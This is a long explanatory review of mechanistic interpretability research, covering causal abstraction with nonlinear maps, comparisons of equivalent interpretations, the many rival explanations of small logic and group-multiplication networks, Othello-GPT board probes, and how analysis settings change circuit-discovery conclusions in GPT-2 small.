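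No linear map can pass this test in general. After a swap along fixed directions, the output is a weighted sum of the six input numbers, while the prediction contains the product of two of them. But a nonlinear map can describe the same activations by

z1 = ab, z2 = a + b + c − ab, z3 = b.

If b is not zero, these three numbers determine the activations, since b = z3, a = z1/z3 and c = z1 + z2 − a − b. The base becomes (2, 4, 2). Replacing its first number with the source's gives (20, 4, 2), which corresponds to activations (10, 2, 12). Their sum is 24, as predicted. The same map works for any other pair of inputs, because the network's output is always z1 + z2.

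The network still only adds, and the multiplication happens in the map, which computes ab from the activations and then produces new activations that match the swapped value.

Sutter and colleagues prove that some map of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
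2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give every high-level variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task counts as an abstraction of the network. The map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, and the interventions are interchanges, including ones that use values produced by earlier interchanges.

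The proof constructs something like a lookup table. It re-describes the activations so that each new coordinate identifies the whole activation pattern. With two coordinates, for example, one input might become (1, 1) and another (2, 2). Swapping the first coordinate of the second input into the first input gives (2, 1), a combination that no input produces by itself. Sutter and colleagues are therefore free to choose which activations (2, 1) translates back into, and they choose ones that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough suitable activations, because uncountably many lead to each output and there are only countably many swaps.

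The second assumption is essential. In the two-unit network, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give activations of (3, 3), but b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. No map, however complicated, can recover b + c from these activations. Large networks may rarely lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random parameters almost surely give different inputs different activations, if one ignores numerical rounding.

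### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with a more flexible map, an invertible neural network, and compared it with the usual linear map.

The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on a version of the two-pairs task in which the objects are lists of numbers. With a linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy for the two "same or different" variables was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Researchers would normally treat such a difference as evidence of where the network holds its intermediate results. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated location. In networks with random parameters, the most complex map still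 reached over 80% accuracy.

The nonlinear map failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. But when Sutter and colleagues reduced the training data from 1,280,000 interventions to 1,000, the map fitted over 99% of the training examples. They concluded that the map was probably too small to represent the very complicated function in their proof, rather than that the theorem fails for this network.

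They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on identifying indirect objects. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the names follow the pattern ABBA or ABAB. "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" follows ABBA, so the answer is the first name, "Mary". Replacing the variable's value with its value from an ABAB prompt should change the answer to the second name, "John".

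With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the maps could still align them with the algorithm, though less well after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

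A model with random parameters doesn't identify indirect objects, so a perfect score can't show that it uses this algorithm to identify them. Its activations probably preserve enough information about the prompt for the map to carry out the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on a million interventions, which gave it plenty of data to learn from.

Linear maps may not always be safe either. In some cases, the linear map was more accurate on the task than the network itself, so it may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because their success follows the network's performance, but say they cannot justify this preference formally. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Requiring linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, but dropping the requirement leaves no principled way to balance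 a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers earlier had a similar dispute about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, and never settled it.

### Restricting the map

One response is to keep the linear restriction and defend it as a hypothesis about networks. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet found a high-level variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly. But there are counterexamples in smaller networks. Some recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, learn to repeat a list of symbols by encoding each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one direction, so a linear map could not swap one without affecting the other, and a search restricted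 to linear maps would miss this mechanism.

Another response is to test the map on new kinds of inputs. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When the test used only new names, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and the linear map also did fairly well. This is good evidence that the maps relied on something in the trained model that the untrained one lacked.

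Geiger and colleagues explain why generalisation should matter. Philosophers faced a similar problem long before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough for an object to carry out a computation, almost every object carries out almost every computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's triviality argument, because it holds even when the mapping must meet a causal requirement of this kind.

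Geiger and colleagues don't reject the maps in the theorem. They think that causal abstraction is necessary for a system to carry out a computation, and they are inclined to think it is sufficient. A researcher can use a map that passes the test to work out how to change the network to produce a predicted effect, and how to change one high-level variable without disturbing the others. If the aim is only to explain one precisely specified behaviour, they find it hard to see what more an explanation would need. They concede that some of the required interventions may be too complicated to find or carry out.

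However, explanations are usually also meant to predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to solve the task with arrows too.

Geiger and colleagues contrast this procedure with a circuit that stores whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. These two values determine whether the second pair matches, so the two-comparison procedure is an abstraction of the circuit. But no part of the circuit compares the second pair on its own. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair didn't match, a researcher has to change the stored comparison and replace the rule that computes the answer. Many people would say the circuit doesn't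 really use the procedure. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition makes sense if we want to predict how the system will deal with new objects. On their view, a linear map is a reasonable restriction for neural networks if it picks out variables that the network uses when it generalises. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would respond to unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

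Requiring the map to generalise rules out a lookup table, which has no entries for new inputs. It doesn't rule out the map that makes the three-unit network seem to multiply, because that map is a short formula that works whenever b is not zero. Excluding this map requires a limit on its form, such as linearity. Neither requirement distinguishes model 1 from model 2 in the three-unit network, since both use simple linear maps and generalise perfectly.

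### Why an interpretation needs a level

If we remove the intermediate sum from models 1 and 2, both become the instruction "output a + b + c", so they differ only at a more detailed level. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that an interpretation is always relative to a choice of level. They define an interpretation as a high-level model that abstracts a circuit and approximately reproduces its output. The model's variables determine the level, and can range from a single variable, computed from the input in one step, to one for every neuron.

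This choice can't be avoided by saying that two networks use the same algorithm if their descriptions match at *some* level. Sun and Toneva prove that this makes the comparison trivial, because any two networks with the same outputs share the one-step description and would count as using the same algorithm. Looking for a more detailed network that both descriptions fit doesn't help either, because one can always build a network that runs both computations side by side and averages their outputs. For models 1 and 2, it would compute (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) separately and return the average, which is the correct sum.

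Researchers need to restrict the map even when they fix the level. Sun and Toneva also show that an invertible map can translate one circuit into another with the same output if each circuit has a variable that does not affect the output. The unused variable can encode everything else about the other circuit, much as the coordinates do in Sutter and colleagues' proof. Researchers who claim that a network uses a certain algorithm should therefore specify both the algorithm's variables and the maps they allowed.

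### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Models 1 and 2 are not equivalent by this definition. The three-unit network that holds a, b and c implements both, but a network whose units hold a + b, c and a constant zero implements only model 1.

To allow for approximate equivalence, they define the distance between two implementations by comparing the values of their variables on the inputs for the task. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of implementations of two interpretations, the distance between the interpretations is

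max( sup_{F in I₁} inf_{G in I₂} d(F, G), sup_{G in I₂} inf_{F in I₁} d(F, G) ).

The result is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other set. It depends on the permitted maps, because they determine which networks count as implementations.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use an indirect test called congruity, which doesn't require anyone to write the interpretations down. For each of two networks, they create variants by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where similarity means how well a linear function can predict one set of activations from the other. If the networks share an interpretation, each outcome should occur about half the time. The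 score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison per network, and s counts how often a network is closer to its own variant. If this always happens, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If it happens half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1.

They first tried this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and only 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the score seems to reflect how closely two procedures are related.

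Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit to identify indirect objects, while Pythia models of various sizes use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M to learn how the much larger Pythia-2.8B does the task. But two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. The families also differ in ways unrelated to this task, which might explain some of the low scores between them.

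Sun and Toneva support the method with theorems that connect interpretations to activations. One of them implies that if two interpretations are within a distance ε of each other, then

difference between activations ≤ (L + 1)ε + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

L measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the activation summary used for the comparison, and Δ bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs. δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network departs from the assumption that every layer's activations and the final output are approximately linear functions of each other. If these terms are large, the activations can differ a great deal even when the interpretations are nearly the same. The theorem is therefore most useful for networks that satisfy this assumption.

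The test also relies on a prior choice of parts. To create variants of the GPT-2 and Pythia models, Sun and Toneva patched attention heads that earlier studies had left out of the circuit. If those studies left out a head that matters, the variant may no longer work the same way as the original, which would make the comparison meaningless.

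## Small networks in which rival explanations can be checked

Researchers can test only a few of the many possible explanations of a language model. But if a network has a handful of neurons, a computer can list every explanation of a given kind and count how many pass a test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked rival explanations of networks that compute simple logical functions. They asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters.

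### Six neurons and thousands of explanations

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They applied two strategies to this network.

The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what remained as a separate network. Eighty-five of the resulting circuits still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, counting activations above some threshold as 1 and the rest as 0. Each neuron's label had to be consistent with the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The average circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

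The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and tried matching their steps to every possible group of neurons, accepting only matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms met this standard, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. The first strategy's figures are underestimates because the search left out circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

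Changing the training didn't eliminate rival explanations. Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per network, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates.

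### Which of these explanations conflict?

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition can count one explanation as two if it is written in two ways. In another network trained on XOR, 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed the intervention test. Two of these were "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". They describe the same procedure in the same neurons, with true and false exchanged at the intermediate steps. The other two only add a redundant check of "A or B".

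Two explanations of this network could place "A or B" in different neurons of the first hidden layer. Both explanations are true if both neurons carry the information, but they conflict if each implies that the other neuron is irrelevant.

Some explanations do make conflicting predictions. One circuit in the same network had 24 consistent sets of labels. In half of them, the first neuron is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1, and the second is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. In the other half, the labels are swapped. This is possible because the first neuron's activation has three levels. It is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. A threshold between the top two levels makes it a NOR gate, and a threshold between the bottom two makes it a NAND gate.

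An interchange intervention can distinguish these labels. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and replace the first neuron's activation with its activation on (0, 0). If the neuron is a NAND gate, it gives 1 for both pairs, so the network's output should stay at 1. If it is a NOR gate, it gives 0 for (0, 1) and 1 for (0, 0), so the output should change to 0. Both sets of labels describe the neuron's activations correctly, but at most one predicts the result of the intervention. The first strategy accepts both because it only requires the labels to fit together.

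The large totals therefore include equivalent explanations, compatible explanations, and explanations of which at least one is wrong. They still show that more than one explanation can pass these tests. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by its simplicity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

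### Two accounts of the same network

Researchers had already disagreed about a slightly larger network, whose task can be pictured with five cards in a row. A permutation is an instruction for rearranging the cards, such as "swap the first two", and there are 120 possible permutations. Following one permutation and then another has the same effect as following a single permutation, which the network has to output. The 120 permutations, combined in this way, form a mathematical structure called the group S5. The hours on a clock form another group, where two members are combined by adding them.

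The network has one hidden layer. For permutations x and y, each neuron computes ReLU(l(x) + r(y)), where l and r are learned tables of numbers. The neuron's activation raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups by means of matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. They proposed that the network combines a and b in three steps:

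1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It gives each answer c a score equal to the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

On a clock, for example, the matrices can be rotations by 30 degrees per hour. The score is then 2 cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 5 + 9, the score is 2 if c is 2, the correct answer, and 1.73 if c is 3.

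In their main S5 network, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. They also recovered ρ(ab) from the activations. Removing the directions that carried ρ(ab) for the more important representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on S5 and S6 but concluded instead that each neuron sorts permutations into sets called cosets. One coset in S5 contains the 24 permutations that move the card in place 5 to place 2.

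One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the combined permutation moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Its input from the first permutation depends only on where the card in place 5 goes, and its input from the second depends only on which card goes to place 1.

| Place | Input if the first permutation moves the card from place 5 here | Input if the second permutation moves the card from here to place 1 |
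|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The two inputs add up to zero only if the places match, in which case the card ends up in place 1. If the first permutation moves it to place 2 but the second takes the card in place 1, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron then activates and lowers the score of every answer that moves the card from place 5 to place 1. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation.

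Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6. In over 99.2% of the neurons, the inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and in most of these they barely varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

### Where the accounts conflicted

Both groups of researchers agreed that the networks' weights are concentrated on a few representations, but they disagreed about what the hidden layer does. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except for a representation whose matrices are single numbers. They also divided the network differently, with one circuit for each subgroup instead of one for each representation. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven basic representations, so the two divisions can't match one to one.

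High scores for the right answers support both procedures equally, because the two procedures rank all the answers in the same way. A permutation of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, whose trace is the number of cards that stay where they are. The trace for ab followed by the reversal of c therefore counts the cards that ab and c send to the same place, which is also the number of cosets of the kind in the table that ab and c share. The representation that mattered most in Chughtai and colleagues' network has a trace one lower than this count. For example, an answer that is correct except for two swapped cards shares three cosets with the right answer and has a trace of 2.

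Stander and colleagues also changed the sign of the neurons' inputs from the permutations. Accuracy fell to zero when they did this for one permutation but stayed at 100% when they did it for both. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, which they argued the matrix account doesn't predict.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeats these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, so the coset account can't apply. The results still went in the same direction. Accuracy was 0% with one sign changed and 99.69% with both changed, and taking the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045. The interventions could have counted against the coset account if they had failed, but their success doesn't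 distinguish it from another mechanism.

### How the neurons work together

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. In the most common case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and the representation's matrices always turn one of these vectors into one of the five. A neuron's input from a permutation depends only on which vector results, so it can take only five values, one for each coset. The input is also a weighted sum of the entries of a representation's matrix. Wu and colleagues prove that any table of inputs with both properties must have this form.

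The earlier accounts were less clear about how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues found one neuron, or a group that acts as one, for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. In terms of cards, this means one for each pair of a starting place and a final place. All of them attach the same five numbers to the places, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Apart from a constant, the penalty that an answer receives is

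penalty = Σ ReLU(n(p) − n(q)), summed over the five cards.

Here q is the place where the first permutation puts the card, p is the place from which the second permutation would have to take it for the answer to be right, and n gives the number attached to each place. For the correct answer, p and q are the same for every card, so the penalty is zero. For a wrong answer, some of the differences are not zero. Since p and q each cover all five places once, the differences add up to zero, so at least one must be positive and the answer receives a penalty. For example, if a wrong answer swaps two cards whose places have the numbers 4 and 2, the differences are 2 and −2, and the penalty is 2.

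This argument works only if all the neurons use the same five numbers. Under the coset account, each neuron can have its own five, so the differences might not cancel and a wrong answer could receive no penalty. The argument also explains the absolute-value result. When the differences add up to zero, their absolute values add up to twice the sum of their ReLUs, so replacing the ReLUs with absolute values doubles every penalty.

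Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn one representation of S5 much more often than another, though both use 4 × 4 matrices, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. For the more common representation, the smallest suitable set has five vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons. The other needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons.

The observations about representations and cosets were therefore both true. Chughtai and colleagues described what the hidden layer produces but didn't explain how its ReLUs produce it. Stander and colleagues explained more about the individual neurons but underestimated how much of their explanation was compatible with the matrix account.

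### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues also tested the accounts in a way that doesn't involve interventions. A good explanation should make it possible to prove that a network is accurate without trying every input. They wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation of it and does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
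2. It calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could reduce this lead.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 points and the real network could reduce that lead by at most 3, the answer is guaranteed. If it could reduce the lead by 7, the program can't guarantee the answer, even if the network is right. An explanation can't get a high score just by stating that the network is accurate, because the program calculates the guarantee from the network's parameters.

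The program must be faster than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which would give the exact accuracy without any explanation. Wu and colleagues' account makes a faster program possible because the lead in the idealised network is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find it.

They trained 100 networks on S5, with an average accuracy of 100%. Their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but gave no useful guarantee for about half. In many of the failures, the neurons didn't all use the same numbers or some of the required pairs were missing. A similar program based on cosets couldn't guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

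A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures how the network gets its answers. A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because the result also depends on how someone turned the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues admit that their program for cosets may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. All 100 networks, including the ones they couldn't explain, fitted the observations about cosets and representations.

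### Whose disc is it?

Othello-GPT is too large for anyone to list its possible explanations, but researchers know exactly what it should track. Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board.

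They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did this accurately, but linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represented the board, but nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player. With these labels, the model's representation of the board state was linear. They could also control the model's predictions by adding and subtracting vectors.

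To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white.

| Disc | Turn | m | t | Colour (m × t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Mine | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
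| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for colour would have to calculate um + vt + w and get a positive result for black and a negative one for white. The results for the two black rows add up to 2w, and so do the results for the two white rows, so w would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore recover the colour. A network without a hidden layer can't compute XOR for the same reason. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying m by t.

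If the probe were given only positions where it was black's turn, t would always be 1 and the colour would equal m. A linear probe would then also work for black and white. The earlier result therefore depended on using one probe for both players' turns.

Both descriptions of the board are true, and if you know whose turn it is, you can translate either into the other without losing information. It was a mistake to conclude from the failure of one set of labels that the network stores the board nonlinearly, because linearity is a relation between the activations and the variables a researcher has chosen. The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A network that uses these labels can apply the same rule on every turn.

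Nanda and colleagues also found hints that the model may use several circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game. Researchers could therefore agree on how the model stores the board and still not know how it uses that information to predict moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and that the models learned similar board features. The original result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one network, but different procedures for updating the board after a move could produce similar features.

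### From small networks to large ones

One small network can refute the claim that a test always leaves only one explanation, but it can't show how often a larger network will have several. In the logic networks, the number of explanations rose with width and fell as the networks learned more gates. Language models are much wider but also do many more things, so these two trends would have opposite effects on the number of explanations.

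To reduce the gap, Méloux and colleagues studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR network. Each of these could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Analyses of pretrained models also sometimes conflict, although researchers find these conflicts by repeating an analysis rather than by listing every explanation.

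The test based on accuracy guarantees would be hard to transfer too. The S5 task has a defined right answer for every input and a mathematical theory, but most uses of language have neither. In a network with many layers, small differences from the idealised version can also grow from one layer to the next, which would make accuracy harder to guarantee.

A correct explanation of one network may be wrong for another, even one of the same size. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5, varying only their random starting points, and found that the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. They call this weak universality, because the networks follow a common principle but implement it in different ways.

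## How the settings of a circuit analysis change its conclusions

Researchers can search for a circuit in a language model many times with different settings and check whether the conclusion changes. Wang and colleagues found the circuit for identifying indirect objects largely by hand, so repeating their work takes a lot of effort. Programs that search for circuits automatically can repeat an analysis thousands of times.

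### What a researcher has to choose

Programs that find circuits treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are mainly attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects a node to a later one that can read its output from the residual stream. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, because a node can read from every earlier layer and a head does so separately through its query, key and value inputs. The program ablates most of the edges and keeps, as the circuit, those that seem to matter for the behaviour.

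Search methods differ in how they test the edges. ACDC, a method from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time. If the model's predictions barely change, ACDC deletes the edge before testing the next. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the derivative of the output, and keeps the edges with the largest results. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the derivative over several points between the original input and the comparison input.

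Suppose two edges, A and B, each carry a 3, the output is their sum capped at 3, and ablation sets an edge to zero. ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still produces an output of 3, and then has to keep the remaining edge. Edge attribution patching gives both edges a score of zero, since a small change in either has no effect, and may drop both. EAP-IG gives each a score of 1.5, because as both edges rise together from 0 to 3, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second.

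The form of ablation matters too. Setting an activation to zero, or to its average, can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is at the centre. Inserting an activation from another input avoids this, but the researcher then has to choose that input. If it differs from the original only in the order of the names, the search will miss any edge that carries the same information in both.

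Researchers also choose a metric. A head that raises the scores of both "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the logit difference between them, but it does affect KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens. Finally, researchers set a threshold that determines how many edges to keep, and decide whether to evaluate individual edges or the whole nodes they come from.

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness were very sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how one ablates the rest of the model. According to Mahale, they concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite later work by Méloux and colleagues on indirect object identification, in which each combination of method and metric recovered a different part of the known circuit and none recovered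 all of it.

### The same behaviour analysed 15,840 times

Two analysts could report different faithfulness scores while agreeing about how the model works, so Mahale measured how often the conclusion itself changes. The question comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of the system. A circuit could be part of this documentation, but it would be of little use if a second competent analyst would have reported something incompatible.

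The experiment tested GPT-2 small on identifying indirect objects. Mahale pre-registered it, committing to a plan and to criteria for success and failure before running it. The plan combined seven versions of gradient-based search with 22 pairings of ablation and comparison input, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of prompts. Four metrics and three size thresholds for each search brought the total to 18,480 specifications. Every option came from a published implementation. One version of the search crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 led to a conclusion.

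A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim of the kind a company might file. The claim states whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, which depends on how many components it involves. Nine different claims occurred. To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the chance that two specifications give different claims:

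F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give claim c. For example, if six analysts out of ten make one claim and the other four make another, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so F is 53%. In the experiment, F was 73.2%, far above the 20% that the plan had set as the limit. If all nine claims had been equally common, it would have been about 89%.

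The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed set of components mainly in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse set mainly in late layers. Mahale says these two claims contradict each other, and they would give a regulator different impressions. But both could describe real circuits, because a small circuit in the late layers can be part of a much larger one. About two-thirds of the circuits supporting the early-layer claim have 10,000 edges, almost a third of the model's edges.

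The next table shows how often two specifications still disagree if they have one thing in common.

| What the two specifications share | Chance of different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Comparison input | 70.9% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Version of the search | 70.2% |
| Form of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
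| Number of edges in the circuit | 27.5% |

Using the same metric reduces disagreement more than matching any other setting, but most pairs still disagree. Matching the number of edges reduces disagreement much more, although that number is a result of the search, not a setting. A regulator could ask for circuits with a certain number of edges, but someone would have to justify that number. Among pairs with the same number of edges, 27.1% still disagree when the claim leaves out size and mentions only the layers.

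These averages combine very different results for small and large circuits. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, whereas at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different claims. So 27% understates the problem for small circuits, which are the ones people have some hope of understanding. But the table may also understate how much standards could help, because it fixes only the ablation or the comparison input at a time, and the combination of the two accounts for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size.

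### Random circuits and matching mistakes

Because the claims vary so much, Mahale tested whether the circuits contain any information about the model by comparing them with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Among pairs of equal size, 27.5% of circuit pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% of random pairs. This suggests that the circuits contain some information about the model, though not enough to make the claims consistent. When pairs of different sizes are included, random pairs disagree less often than circuit pairs, at 67.7%. That comparison favours the random sets, because any random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and so always gives the same claim.

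The circuits had few edges in common, with a median Jaccard overlap of only 4%. Jaccard overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them, so it is low whenever the circuits differ greatly in size. A 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.1%, even though the two don't conflict.

Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Mahale tested this by checking whether they were right and wrong on the same examples. On average, two circuits agreed in this sense on 60.3% of examples. Some agreement is inevitable, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of examples even if their mistakes are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

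κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, kappa is 0 if the circuits agree on 82% of examples and 0.5 if they agree on 91%. The circuits for indirect objects had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing where one circuit goes wrong barely helps predict where another will. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is the most thorough test so far of how settings affect a conclusion about one circuit, but it is a single-author preprint covering one model and one task. When it appeared in August 2026, a planned replication on Pythia-160M had not yet been run. The author also devised the program that turns circuits into claims. Moving the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" changes the result only slightly, to between 70% and 77%. A more serious limitation is that the claims don't describe what any component does.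 Two analysts could place the behaviour in different layers and still agree that the model discards repeated names.

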